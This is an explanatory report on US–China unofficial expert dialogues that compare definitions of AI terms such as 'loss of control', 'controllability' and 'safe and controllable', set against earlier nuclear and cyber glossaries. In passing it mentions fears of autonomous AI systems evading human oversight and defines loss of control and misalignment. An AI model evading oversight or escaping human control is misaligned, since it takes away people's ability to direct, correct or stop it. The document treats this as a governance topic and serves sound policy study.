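# Shared AI safety terminology in US–China expert dialogues

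## Who is talking, and why they began with words

Since 2019, American and Chinese experts have met outside official channels to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), and have spent much of that time discussing what each side means by its words. Most of the work on vocabulary comes from one series of meetings run by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The participants are mainly security specialists: former officials, retired officers, lawyers and scholars of international relations. Since 2024 the two teams have published definitions of terms such as "autonomous weapons system" and "loss of control", which broadly means that humans can no longer direct, oversee or stop an AI system.

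The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a separate series in which Chinese and Western AI scientists discuss the technology's risks. The scientists sign joint statements, including some on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, while the security specialists mostly compare definitions.

The two governments have talked about AI much less than the experts have. They held one formal meeting on it in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed on a single principle about nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the presidents agreed to set up a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents, so an official in Beijing or Washington may one day have to act on a warning that uses one of the experts' terms.

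### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats call formal talks between governments Track I. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) defines Track II as informal contacts between private citizens or groups. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but a few serving officials attend.

The term "private citizens" understates the government and military ties of some of the people in the Brookings–CISS talks. Colin Kahl, who has led the American team in recent years, was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. Zhu Qichao, an early leader of the Chinese project, worked at the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. The team list in CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) includes two retired senior colonels and ends by mentioning a few important members "who prefer not to be identified".

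The participants have no power to commit anyone, so a professor can try out an idea that would in effect be an offer if an official raised it with a foreign counterpart. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, said in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" over whatever comes out of such meetings. He also said that people in government don't have time to sit through 100 hours of discussion or write a 50-page study of each question. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which helps run a Track II dialogue on nuclear security, adds that when relations sour, officials may find it politically difficult to meet at all, even on an unrelated subject.

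Participants pass ideas back to government informally. One participant in another US–China Track II dialogue told DefenseScoop (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024) that former officials talk to their old colleagues "over a beer". That American team also met Pentagon officials before leaving for Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. The participant assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to gather intelligence, but did not much mind, because a message sent that way reaches the other government faster.

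Guest and Williams examine two worries that are more serious: experts might pass on knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or reveal how capable their own country's systems are when their government would rather keep that secret. Definitions drawn from published documents carry little of either risk, which helps explain why they suit this kind of meeting.

### The Brookings–CISS dialogue

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, traced the dialogue to a session on AI at Tsinghua's annual security forum in July 2019. Xiao recalled in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion among the participants, that Brookings then proposed a bilateral dialogue. The first round took place in Beijing that October.

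Chris Meserole, who helped launch the project at Brookings, said in the same discussion that the founders feared an arms race. Each country could end up building military AI because it saw the other doing so, and the two had hardly any channels for explaining their intentions. Meserole's colleagues also saw a precedent in nuclear history, where they believed useful norms had first taken hold between two rivals and then spread to other countries.

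The money came from the Berggruen Institute, an American research organisation, and the Minderoo Foundation, the philanthropy of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, by the charity Founders Pledge, lists a further $100,000 grant that the charity made or advised on.

Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* says the teams met in neutral countries, which is true of most of the in-person meetings but not the first. The second was in Munich in February 2020, and CISS (2022) records that the next four took place by video link. The teams later met in Milan, Bali, Venice and Dubai, and three more times in Munich. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds by June 2026.

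The participants kept the talks confidential for more than a year. The two chairs, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US Marine general who was then president of Brookings, gave the first public account in December 2020. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes an entirely military agenda. The teams had asked whether some targets should be off limits to weapons that use AI, how to keep such weapons under human oversight, what data to exclude from their training, and what part the two countries should play in writing international rules. They agreed that these weapons must comply with international law and operate "under appropriate human oversight or control".

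The Chinese team also proposed sorting weapons into five grades, from semi-automated to fully automated. Such a scale is useful only if both sides would put the same weapon in the same grade, and they found they could not yet be sure of that.

### How the teams came to want a glossary

From the early rounds onwards, each team wrote down its understanding of a topic and sent it to the other in advance. Meserole thought the most valuable memos were those on how AI systems fail. These memos made it harder for the Americans or the Chinese to believe that the other side did not understand the dangers, a belief that would have given them a reason to cut corners themselves.

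The teams also worked through imagined crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, made sure that an accident in the story could have been either country's. The exercises let people discuss very sensitive subjects, including nuclear use, and showed where the two sides had misread each other. CISS reports that the fifth round, in October 2021, included one session on five such scenarios and another in which the experts "compared notes" on key military terms. Six months later they did the same for lethal autonomous weapons (roughly, weapons that can select and attack people without further human input), though the exact definition was itself at issue.

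The other Track II dialogue had a similar difficulty. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined it in about 2020, when it was working on its own definitions. He told DefenseScoop that the two sides looked at lethal autonomous weapons differently and had been "talking past each other" until both put their views on paper. Even plain words could cause trouble, since the Chinese term for what the Americans called a "system" might be translated as "platform".

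By 2023 the subject had grown and was causing more confusion. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined the terminology work that September, recalled that everybody agreed AI's risks had to be managed but that the experts kept having to ask which risks they meant. Some of the dangers they discussed were old cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse. Kahl called the lack of shared definitions a "limiting factor" in understanding the other side's views.

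In 2022 the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) published a joint glossary of nuclear terms after, by Xiao's account, ten years of difficult talks. Xiao reasoned that if five governments could do that, two teams of experts could try it for AI.

At their seventh round, the teams founded a working group on terminology, which CISS says first met on 10 August 2023. CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and 25 terms were on both lists. In September the experts still planned to settle the principles of a "joint glossary" and then publish it, according to CISS (2023).

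CISS's interim report of April 2024 described the 25 common terms as "achieving joint interpretation", which seems too strong. The teams had discussed only the first six at the ninth round that February, and Brookings described the exercise as a comparison of definitions that each government's agencies had already published. In August 2024 the teams accordingly released a parallel glossary, in which each side wrote its own definitions. Dong defended the value of comparing separate definitions. When the group discussed "meaningful human control", the idea that a person must make an informed decision about a weapon's use, the experts also wanted to learn why their definitions differed.

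The first six terms all related to weapons, but later work moved towards the behaviour of AI itself. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that at the twelfth round, in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks and defined nine of them. The fourteenth round, held in Munich a year later, focused on the terminology of "loss of control", according to CISS (2026).

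That discussion assumes knowledge of some technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An AI agent is a system, usually built on such a model, that works on a task through a series of actions, such as running programs or sending messages, without a person directing every step. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended.

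### The official talks of 2023 and 2024

The official track began later. In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Officials and experts from both countries then met in Geneva in May 2024.

They achieved little there. OODA Loop's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that afterwards the Americans spoke of China's misuse of the technology and the Chinese of Washington's "restrictions and pressure". Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, says the meeting identified areas of risk for further work, but concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that it produced no significant results. Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings and has been a leader of the Track II project, called the meeting "shambolic". He says the diplomats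 had not prepared it properly, so the two delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they might achieve.

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, and affirmed for the first time "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan said that nobody had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and that the point was to start from a basic principle and build on it.

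This promise took more than a year to negotiate, even though no sane government would do what it rules out. Sullivan explained in a later article why it was hard to get. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China could agree only by publicly taking a different position from Russia.

The principle also covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It leaves open how far AI may shape the information a leader uses to make that decision. In Xiao and colleagues' report, Sun Chenghao of CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and wants the two countries to work out the limits. The agreed wording does not define "human control" either, which was one of the ideas the experts had been trying to define.

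### Did the experts help to bring the statement about?

Participants in the Brookings–CISS dialogue have claimed credit for helping to shape the Lima statement, some more carefully than others. In January 2025 Kahl said that keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions had emerged as an area of agreement in the Track II talks, and that the group was proud that the two presidents had endorsed it. He was claiming only that the talks reached agreement before the presidents did, and Brookings' commentary of April 2024 supports this. Published seven months before Lima, it lists a common understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

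Forrest, whose foundation paid for much of the work, went further at the same event, saying of the progress on human control that "it came from the publication of a common glossary". The dates make this unlikely. The experts had reached their nuclear understanding at least four months before the glossary appeared, and by August 2024 the governments had been negotiating for most of a year. The Geraldton Guardian's *Andrew Forrest speaks out on concerns for unconstrained AI use* states that the talks "resulted in" the presidents' agreement, but it adds little independent evidence because the newspaper was reporting Forrest's remarks.

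Sullivan, who was in a position to know about the American side, does not confirm the claim. The 2026 article calls Track II discussions valuable but says there is "no substitute" for talks between governments, and it credits the statement to negotiation. The White House also did not need the experts to give it the idea. In a June 2023 speech, reported in Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, Sullivan was already seeking a global accord to keep a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons. The shared positions that Fu and Allen published in 2020 did not mention nuclear decisions, so the experts reached their position on them between then and April 2024. It is not clear whether they or the White House did so first.

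An official route also led to the agreement. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* mentions that the two governments had a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024.

If the experts made a difference, they probably did so in Beijing, by showing that Chinese specialists could accept an American-sponsored idea on its merits. This is a guess, and the Chinese participants have not insisted on it. Sun's account of 2024 presents the nuclear principle as a consensus between the two presidents and describes Track II as an "important supplementary channel" that can eventually support official talks.

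## Parallel glossaries, joint glossaries and official definitions

Participants in the Brookings–CISS dialogue use "the glossary" to mean two documents, one American and one Chinese. The two teams define the same terms, but neither has accepted the other's definitions. Such a parallel glossary requires more of the teams than a list of translations would, but less than a joint glossary or a law.

### What each kind of document commits its authors to

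People who compile a translation list match each term with its usual equivalent in the other language, such as 无人驾驶航空器 with "unmanned aircraft". They don't guarantee that Chinese and American officers would apply the two terms to the same machines.

In a parallel glossary, each side writes its own definition of a term. The American entry for "unmanned aircraft", published online by the Brookings Institution (2024), covers any "aircraft or balloon" that carries no operator and can fly by remote control or by following a program. The Chinese entry, in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), requires the aircraft to have its own power system and no pilot on board. A balloon that has no engine and steers by rising and sinking between winds would be an unmanned aircraft under the American definition, but arguably not under the Chinese one. The teams don't have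 to resolve this difference, because each is responsible only for describing its own side's usage fairly.

In a joint glossary, US and Chinese experts would have to agree on one definition of a disputed term or leave it out. Anyone could then hold either side to the agreed wording. Such a text needs a lot of upkeep, even between friendly governments. The second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* added 13 terms and amended 24.

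A legally binding definition determines who has to obey a rule. The Chinese definition of a drone is one example. The Chinese-language edition of the glossary, Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), traces it in a footnote to a 2023 regulation on drone flights from the State Council and the Central Military Commission, China's top civil and military authorities. Anyone who flies a drone in China is subject to that definition, whether or not they agree with it. To give a definition similar force between two countries, the governments would normally have to put it in a treaty.

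Many official definitions have less reach than a law. The Pentagon's directive defining an autonomous weapon binds its own staff but not Chinese officials, and a Chinese national standard marked GB/T is recommended, not compulsory. Copying an official definition into a glossary does not give the glossary the same authority. The drone definition, for example, is law in the regulation, but the CISS document includes it only as information about Chinese law.

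### Why the Brookings–CISS glossaries are parallel

According to the introduction to the American text, the two teams saw a need for "parallel glossaries of AI terms". CISS likewise describes the teams as exchanging "their respective definitions".

The teams did agree on the list of headings. Both texts of August 2024 have the same 26 headings in the same order, in five groups that run from weapons to the relationship between humans and machines. One team had very little to write under some of them. The Chinese team notes that "meaningful human control" is a scholars' phrase and not an official military term. For "chain of command", they offer the nearest Chinese idea, the "command relationship". "Decision point", which in American doctrine means the place and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision, has no close Chinese match either, so they describe the commander's act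 of reaching a decision.

The Americans had the same difficulty with "intelligent weapons". The Chinese authors had compiled their entry from twenty years of Chinese scholarship. The American team had no such category to draw on and instead quoted a definition of intelligence in unmanned systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

These entries are some of the most useful in the parallel glossary, because an interpreter can learn from them that the other side has no ready equivalent for a term and may be improvising one. They would have been the obvious entries to cut from a joint glossary.

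The format also lets mistakes through. The Chinese edition renders "meaningful human control" as 有目的的人类控制, which translates back as "purposeful human control". The difference matters because a weapon's operator can have a clear purpose and still know far too little about the target. Anyone compiling a joint translation list would have had to notice and defend the choice, but here each team was responsible only for its own text.

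Press coverage has blurred the distinction. Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, a China Daily report on the January 2025 public discussion, credits Colin Kahl with calling the product a "shared glossary" and adds that it gives experts from both countries a common framework. In the Brookings transcript, Kahl mentions only "a glossary" that the two teams had worked together to build. The reporter's error is understandable, since other speakers at the event used the words "common" and "joint". Ryan Hass, the moderator, described the dialogue better when he told the audience it was "not an exercise in finding the lowest common denominator" but an attempt to clarify what each side thought.

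### Three releases in seventeen months

The teams published the 26 original entries on 30 August 2024. The Chinese title, "interim findings", implied that more would follow, and Brookings calls its version a "living document".

The next release contained the nine risk terms, out of 20 proposed, that each side had defined at the Munich round of February 2025. Brookings added its versions on 15 March, and CISS posted the first part of its "glossary research" on AI risks a week later. The American additions are catastrophic risk, existential risk, controllability, governability, intentional escalation, unintentional escalation, strategic stability, dual-use technology and the "out of control AI-powered military crisis". Most of the 2024 entries had named a machine, a technique or a procedure, while the new ones name things that might go wrong or qualities meant to prevent them, which technical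 manuals are much less likely to define.

In January 2026 the teams each released an entry for a single term, "loss of control". Brookings added its definition on 20 January, and Tsinghua CISS posted the Chinese text, dated 28 December 2025, the same day. The American entry is one sentence long, while Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) runs to several pages in Chinese and English, with an overview, a definition, a list of countermeasures and two tests borrowed from international law. Both appeared shortly before the Munich round on that term, so they were opening positions for the discussion.

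The teams defined 36 terms in about two and a half years from the working group's first meeting. That is slow for a format that doesn't require agreement, and the number of new terms fell from 26 to nine and then to one. Part of the reason is probably that the teams had run out of terms with existing definitions. The Chinese paper on loss of control says at the start that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term as applied to AI, so its author had to develop one.

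### The authors

The American text does not name its authors. It credits "the U.S. experts involved in the Brookings-Tsinghua CISS dialogue" with compiling and reviewing the definitions, and thanks by name only the Brookings staff who coordinated the project, edited the text and designed the web page. Some participants, such as Kahl, are publicly known, but a Chinese reader cannot tell which experts wrote or approved a particular entry.

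Fourteen people signed the Chinese glossary of 2024. Half of them work at CISS itself, including Xiao Qian, Dong Ting and Sun Chenghao. Four have present or past posts at military universities:

- Zhu Qichao directs a strategy institute at the National University of Defense Technology.
- Xie Haibin is a professor of intelligent science at the same university.
- Xu Weidi, a retired senior colonel, was a research fellow at the National Defense University.
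- Zhang Ling, also a retired senior colonel, taught at the National Defense University's security college.

The other three are Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, Qi Haotian of Peking University and Li Qiang, who heads the military law institute at China University of Political Science and Law. Li is the only named author of the paper on loss of control, which helps to explain its legal tests.

The Chinese glossary is not an official text, and no ministry has signed it. But two serving professors at a military university did, and they are unlikely to have signed definitions that their superiors disliked. An American official could reasonably take the 2024 text as a guide to what the Chinese armed forces find acceptable. Li's paper is a weaker guide, because it has one civilian author and deals with a term that had no settled meaning in Chinese.

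### Where the definitions come from

Both teams preferred to quote existing definitions. The Americans took most of their definitions of military terms from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, its manuals on joint operations and targeting, and Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. They took "deep learning" and "neural networks" from the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress set up, and several terms for unmanned systems from NIST. Where the government had nothing suitable, they used think tanks. Their three conditions for meaningful human control come from a 2015 primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre at the Center for a New American Security. The Pentagon's directive instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so neither team could quote an official definition of meaningful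 human control.

The Chinese team used equivalent Chinese books, including the People's Liberation Army's 2011 dictionary of military terms and the *China Military Encyclopaedia*. For technical terms it relied on national standards, above all the 2022 AI terminology standard, and on government white papers about standardisation. For autonomous weapons it reproduced part of a working paper that China submitted in 2022 to the United Nations (UN) talks on such weapons. That paper was a negotiating document, and much of the entry sets out China's diplomatic position rather than defining the term, including a warning that a general ban might harm countries' legitimate defence.

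The Chinese-language edition has much fuller notes than the English one. The entry on "controllability" lists its sources only in the Chinese edition, and they include two Foreign Ministry position papers, one on military uses of AI and one on AI ethics. An American who works from the English translation would not learn how closely the entry's wording follows government policy. The English edition also omits a passage on "third-generation" AI, taken from an article by the computer scientists Zhang Bo and Zhu Jun and others.

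The American and Chinese footnotes have no sources in common, but the two sides were not working in complete isolation. The American entry for an unmanned system, taken from a 2004 NIST document, describes an electro-mechanical system with no operator aboard that can "exert its power" to perform missions. The Chinese entry cites no source but uses almost the same words, including the odd phrase about exerting power. It reads like a translation of the American definition, in which case the two teams share a definition they never announced.

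The Americans and Li had fewer official definitions to quote for the later terms, which include those that matter most in an AI emergency. Four of the ten terms that the Americans added in 2025 and 2026 have no source: controllability, strategic stability, loss of control and the out-of-control military crisis. They adapted the two escalation terms from a primer by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon. They cite a book about American defence planning in the 1960s for catastrophic and existential risk, and a State Department page about the European Union's export controls for dual-use technology. Li combined a dictionary, a textbook on command and control, a white paper on AI agents and the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a Chinese standards document of September 2025 that lists AI risks.

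The American team used official publications where it could, but it warns that "in no case are definitions offered as official or authoritative". It calls the definitions "interim" and states that official policy will supersede them. The Pentagon has already replaced one of the texts that the team quoted, Directive 3000.09, and the American footnotes cite both the 2012 and the 2023 versions. The Chinese glossary has no comparable notice, apart from the word "interim" in its title, and begins directly with the definition of a weapon.

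### The nuclear glossary of 2008

American and Chinese experts had written a glossary together once before, and that one was largely joint. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had been meeting with a group of Chinese arms-control scientists for almost twenty years. Many participants spoke both languages and the interpreters were good, but the two groups kept finding that they understood the same terms differently. In April 2006 they decided to write a glossary.

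The National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, published in 2008, has about 1,000 terms. According to its preface, the Chinese group drew up the first list of terms. The two sides then worked mainly by email and met in Beijing in September 2006 and March 2007. They sent the draft to reviewers in both countries and settled the text in November 2007.

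The glossary combined kinds of document that are easily confused. For most terms, it gave the English beside the Chinese without a definition, because misunderstanding seemed unlikely. The National Academies had planned to define only about 100 terms. Where a word had one meaning in one language and several possible counterparts in the other, the glossary gave a common definition in both languages. Where people used the same words differently even within one language, it usually gave an agreed translation and then listed the meanings a reader might meet, for example among soldiers or diplomats.

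This gave them a way to deal with disagreement over a term without deleting it. They wanted the two sides to agree on meanings where they could, and otherwise at least to know how the other used the word. The preface mentions no term that they gave up on. They seem to have been fairly tolerant of each other's vocabulary, since the index includes "hegemonism" and "assassin's mace", which are typical of Chinese writing, as well as the American term "tailored deterrence". The main restriction was that everything in the book had to be unclassified.

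The nuclear glossary also used sources in a set order of preference, with international documents first, official government documents second, and respected dictionaries or handbooks last. Starting with international texts often provided wording that several governments had already accepted. The Brookings and CISS teams could seldom do this, because most of those nuclear texts have no AI equivalent.

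Both groups were unofficial but had close links to their governments. The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for American nuclear warheads, paid for the American side's work. Of the two technical leaders, Richard Garwin had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, and Hu Side came from the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons. One of the Chinese reviewers worked for the army's armaments department.

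*US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (Physics Today, 2008) reports that the Academies presented the book on 20 November 2008. The best evidence that anybody used it is a statement on the National Academies' project page that the work "led to" the official glossary of the five nuclear powers. This is the Academies' assessment of their own project, but the dates fit. BASIC (2015), a British research group on nuclear disarmament, records that the five powers discussed creating a glossary at a meeting in London in 2009, the year after the book appeared, and that China then took charge of the drafting.

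### The five powers' glossary

The five governments, which diplomats call the P5, set up a working group in 2011. Its members met in Beijing every September from 2012 to 2014 and kept in touch between meetings. According to the foreword to the Chinese edition, the P5's *五核国核术语* (2015), the resulting glossary has 227 terms in six chapters, on subjects from arms control and nuclear testing to nuclear energy. On 4 May 2015, China submitted the glossary on behalf of all five governments to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference.

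The group worked by consensus, so any one of the five could keep a definition out. The foreword does not list the terms they failed to agree on, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing term was too contentious or merely unimportant. The 2008 book is more informative because it includes the competing meanings.

The five governments negotiated for four years but declined to be bound by their own definitions. They state in the foreword that the glossary has no legal status, does not affect what the same terms mean in other agreements or in national law, and must not constrain them politically in discussions of present or future agreements. This goes further than the American experts' 2024 disclaimer. Unlike those experts, who had no authority to bind their government, the five governments could have made the definitions binding and chose not to.

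At a conference in Beijing in January 2019, the P5 decided to begin a second phase of the project, according to the foreword to their *Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022). China submitted the new edition on behalf of all five at the end of 2021. Xiao Qian's figure of ten years of talks is about right for both phases together, but the first edition had been available since 2015.

The glossary's influence on later work is easier to show than its use in diplomacy. If the National Academies are right about its origins, an unofficial US–Chinese glossary led to the five governments' official one, which then encouraged the Brookings and CISS teams to attempt theirs. There is no known public case of the five governments using a definition from the official glossary to settle a disagreement in a negotiation or a crisis.

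### The US–Russian cyber glossaries

American and Russian experts tried something similar for conflict in computer networks. In 2011, the EastWest Institute, a think tank in New York, and the Information Security Institute at Moscow State University published *Critical Terminology Foundations*, which defined 20 terms. A second report in 2014 added another 20. This was a fully joint glossary, because the national teams argued over each term, including "cyber war" and "cyber attack", until both accepted one definition in English and Russian.

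The Russian and American teams could agree on definitions only by postponing their largest disagreement. The Russians wanted to discuss "information security", which for them includes the effect of information on a population as well as the protection of computers. This sounded like a justification for censorship to the Americans, who wanted to discuss "cybersecurity". The teams recognised information as the broader subject, but left it for later and defined only the "cyber" terms within it.

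There is no clear evidence that either government adopted the 40 definitions. In June 2013, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to open direct lines for warnings about computer incidents. Their joint statement referred to threats involving "information and communications technologies", a phrase that let them avoid choosing between the American term and the Russian one.

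## Artificial intelligence, super intelligence, safety and security

Until September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed on what to call the technology. The Chinese term 人工智能 (réngōng zhìnéng) is a literal translation of "artificial intelligence", but the experts defined the two terms differently.

### Two definitions of artificial intelligence

The American entry in Brookings' glossary comes from the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy. It defines AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks "that normally require human intelligence", such as recognising patterns or drawing conclusions. The Chinese entry, which Tsinghua CISS took from a 2018 white paper on technical standards, covers the "theories, methods, technologies and application systems" that use digital computers to simulate, extend and expand human intelligence. It adds that AI perceives its environment, acquires knowledge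 and uses it to get the best results.

The American definition covers any machine doing a task that would otherwise need a thinking person, however engineers built it. The Chinese definition depends partly on the method used and also includes the research field, so an algorithm that exists only on paper could be AI in the Chinese sense but not in the American one.

A missile-warning computer might compare satellite readings with fixed thresholds and raise the alarm when a reading is too high. It is AI by the American definition, because it draws a conclusion that would otherwise need a trained analyst. It may not be AI by the Chinese one, because the program never acquires any knowledge. In 1983, a Soviet system of this kind mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. If a similar error happened now, an American could call it an AI incident and a Chinese officer could reasonably call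 it an ordinary computer fault. Both definitions cover chatbots and AI agents, so the experts would disagree only about marginal cases.

American law has a third definition of artificial intelligence, which Congress enacted more than three years before the glossaries appeared. It covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. This includes both the missile-warning computer and software that recommends films. The American experts chose the Pentagon's definition instead. Their choice mattered little until 2026, when the president used the statute to define "Super Intelligence".

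### 安全: safety or security

English speakers who work on AI usually say "safety" when discussing harm that a system does by accident or through its own behaviour, and "security" when discussing protection against people such as hackers and spies, or the interests of the state. Chinese has one ordinary word for both, 安全 (ānquán). The word beside it often shows which meaning is intended, as in 食品安全 (food safety) and 国家安全 (national security), but 人工智能安全 could be either AI safety or AI security. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to show that its priorities had changed, but both names usually have the same Chinese translation.

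English translators have to choose between "safe" and "secure" for 安全, and they do not always make the same choice. The CISS glossary quotes China's 2022 working paper on autonomous weapons twice. It cites the Chinese text for one passage, and its English version describes acceptable weapons as "safely, credibly, reliably, and controllably used". For the other, it cites the English text that China submitted to the UN, which calls for weapons that are "secure, reliable, manageable". Both passages use 安全 and 可控 (kěkòng) in Chinese. An English reader could easily think that China had set two separate requirements, one against accidents and one against hackers, or that a "manageable" weapon needs less human control than a "controllable" one.

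The glossary's entry on trustworthy AI borrows from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023, and keeps the official English wording that AI must develop "on the premise of ensuring social security". The Chinese phrase, 社会安全, means the safety and order of society rather than welfare payments such as pensions. Chinese doctrine treats it as a branch of national security.

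Translating 安全 as either "safety" or "security" can mislead readers about what a document covers. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 comes from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, whose name also contains 安全. Someone who knows only the framework's English title may expect a document about accidents and runaway systems, but it also covers data leaks and cyberattacks. The same committee's "basic security requirements" for generative AI services sound like rules against hacking, but much of the text is about what a chatbot may say, and its list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values".

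*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association as a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI. The association's Chinese name reverses the order of the English one, putting development before 安全 (safety or security), and calls the body a research network. Foreigners who read the English name may overestimate how high safety ranks.

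### 可控 and what it can imply

可控 means "able to be controlled". Tsinghua CISS's Chinese paper on loss of control explains the ordinary sense of the verb 控制 as steering or mastering something so that it stays within bounds. In the 2024 glossary, the Chinese team equates controllability with "human control", meaning that people must be able to direct, supervise, suspend or terminate a system's behaviour, and that a human must bear final responsibility for it.

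The shorter American entry defines the same term differently, as the ability to understand, regulate and manage how an AI system reaches its decisions and what it produces. If engineers can stop a large language model at any moment but cannot explain its answers, the model comes close to meeting the Chinese definition, provided somebody is accountable for it. It arguably fails the American one, which requires understanding. The Americans list the ability to switch a system off separately, under "governability".

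The phrase "safe and controllable" sounds purely technical in English. The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for a debate in which a peer asked how the government would keep advanced AI "safe and controllable", after the head of MI5 warned of autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. The Chinese equivalent, 安全可控, can have that meaning too, but it also has a history in industrial policy. The National Security Law of 2015 sets the goal of making core network technology and the information systems in important sectors 安全可控, which translators usually render as "secure and controllable". The concern there is that a foreign supplier might tamper with equipment or stop supplying it. Foreign companies feared that officials would use the phrase to favour Chinese products.

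A related slogan, 自主可控, is more explicit about self-reliance. Xi Jinping used it in April 2025 when he called for China to build its own base of AI hardware and software. 自主 is also the word for "autonomous" in "autonomous weapon", so a careless translator could render a call for Chinese chips as a call for autonomous machines.

"Safe and controllable" AI can also refer to political control over what AI systems tell the public, as in the rules on socialist values. An American who hears a Chinese official use the phrase therefore needs to know the context. It can be code for censorship or protectionism, but the 2022 working paper is clearly about human oversight, specifically whether people can intervene in the use of a weapon. China's slogan that "AI safety is a global public good" can also mislead. An English reader may take it as a point about preventing accidents, but according to a commentary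 from CISS, China uses it to argue that a few nations should not monopolise the governance of AI risk.

### The "super intelligence" episode

President Donald Trump proposed a new name for AI at the UN General Assembly in the week of 21 September 2026. He argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The computer scientist John McCarthy had used the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop. Trump asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first.

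Xi was in Washington on a state visit from Wednesday to Friday of that week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarised the list of results that the White House published late on Friday night. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" or "SI", to hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for "SI incidents". *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the channel, but attributed the agreement to use the name "super intelligence" only to the White House.

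On Saturday the Chinese government used the old term, artificial intelligence, when describing the same arrangements. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a channel for "AI-related incidents". The Chinese list of outcomes, which the Hong Kong China News Agency quoted, uses 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) for both.

A Foreign Ministry spokesperson was asked about the difference that day and, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the choice of term, and that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus". The ministry's Chinese text refers to the term China respects as a 提法, a particular way of putting something. Chinese officials choose their own 提法 with great care, and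 the spokesperson described this one as the American side's. The ministry would also be unlikely to offer to seek a consensus that its president had just reached. The White House probably overstated the agreement. My best guess is that Xi or his officials simply raised no objection to the Americans using their own term.

The White House announced that China would use the new name before Trump ordered American agencies to do so in Executive Order 14434, which he signed on 29 September. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that agencies must use "Super Intelligence" in new letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term. The order gives Super Intelligence the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so the term includes software that recommends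 films. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress.

### The older meaning of superintelligence

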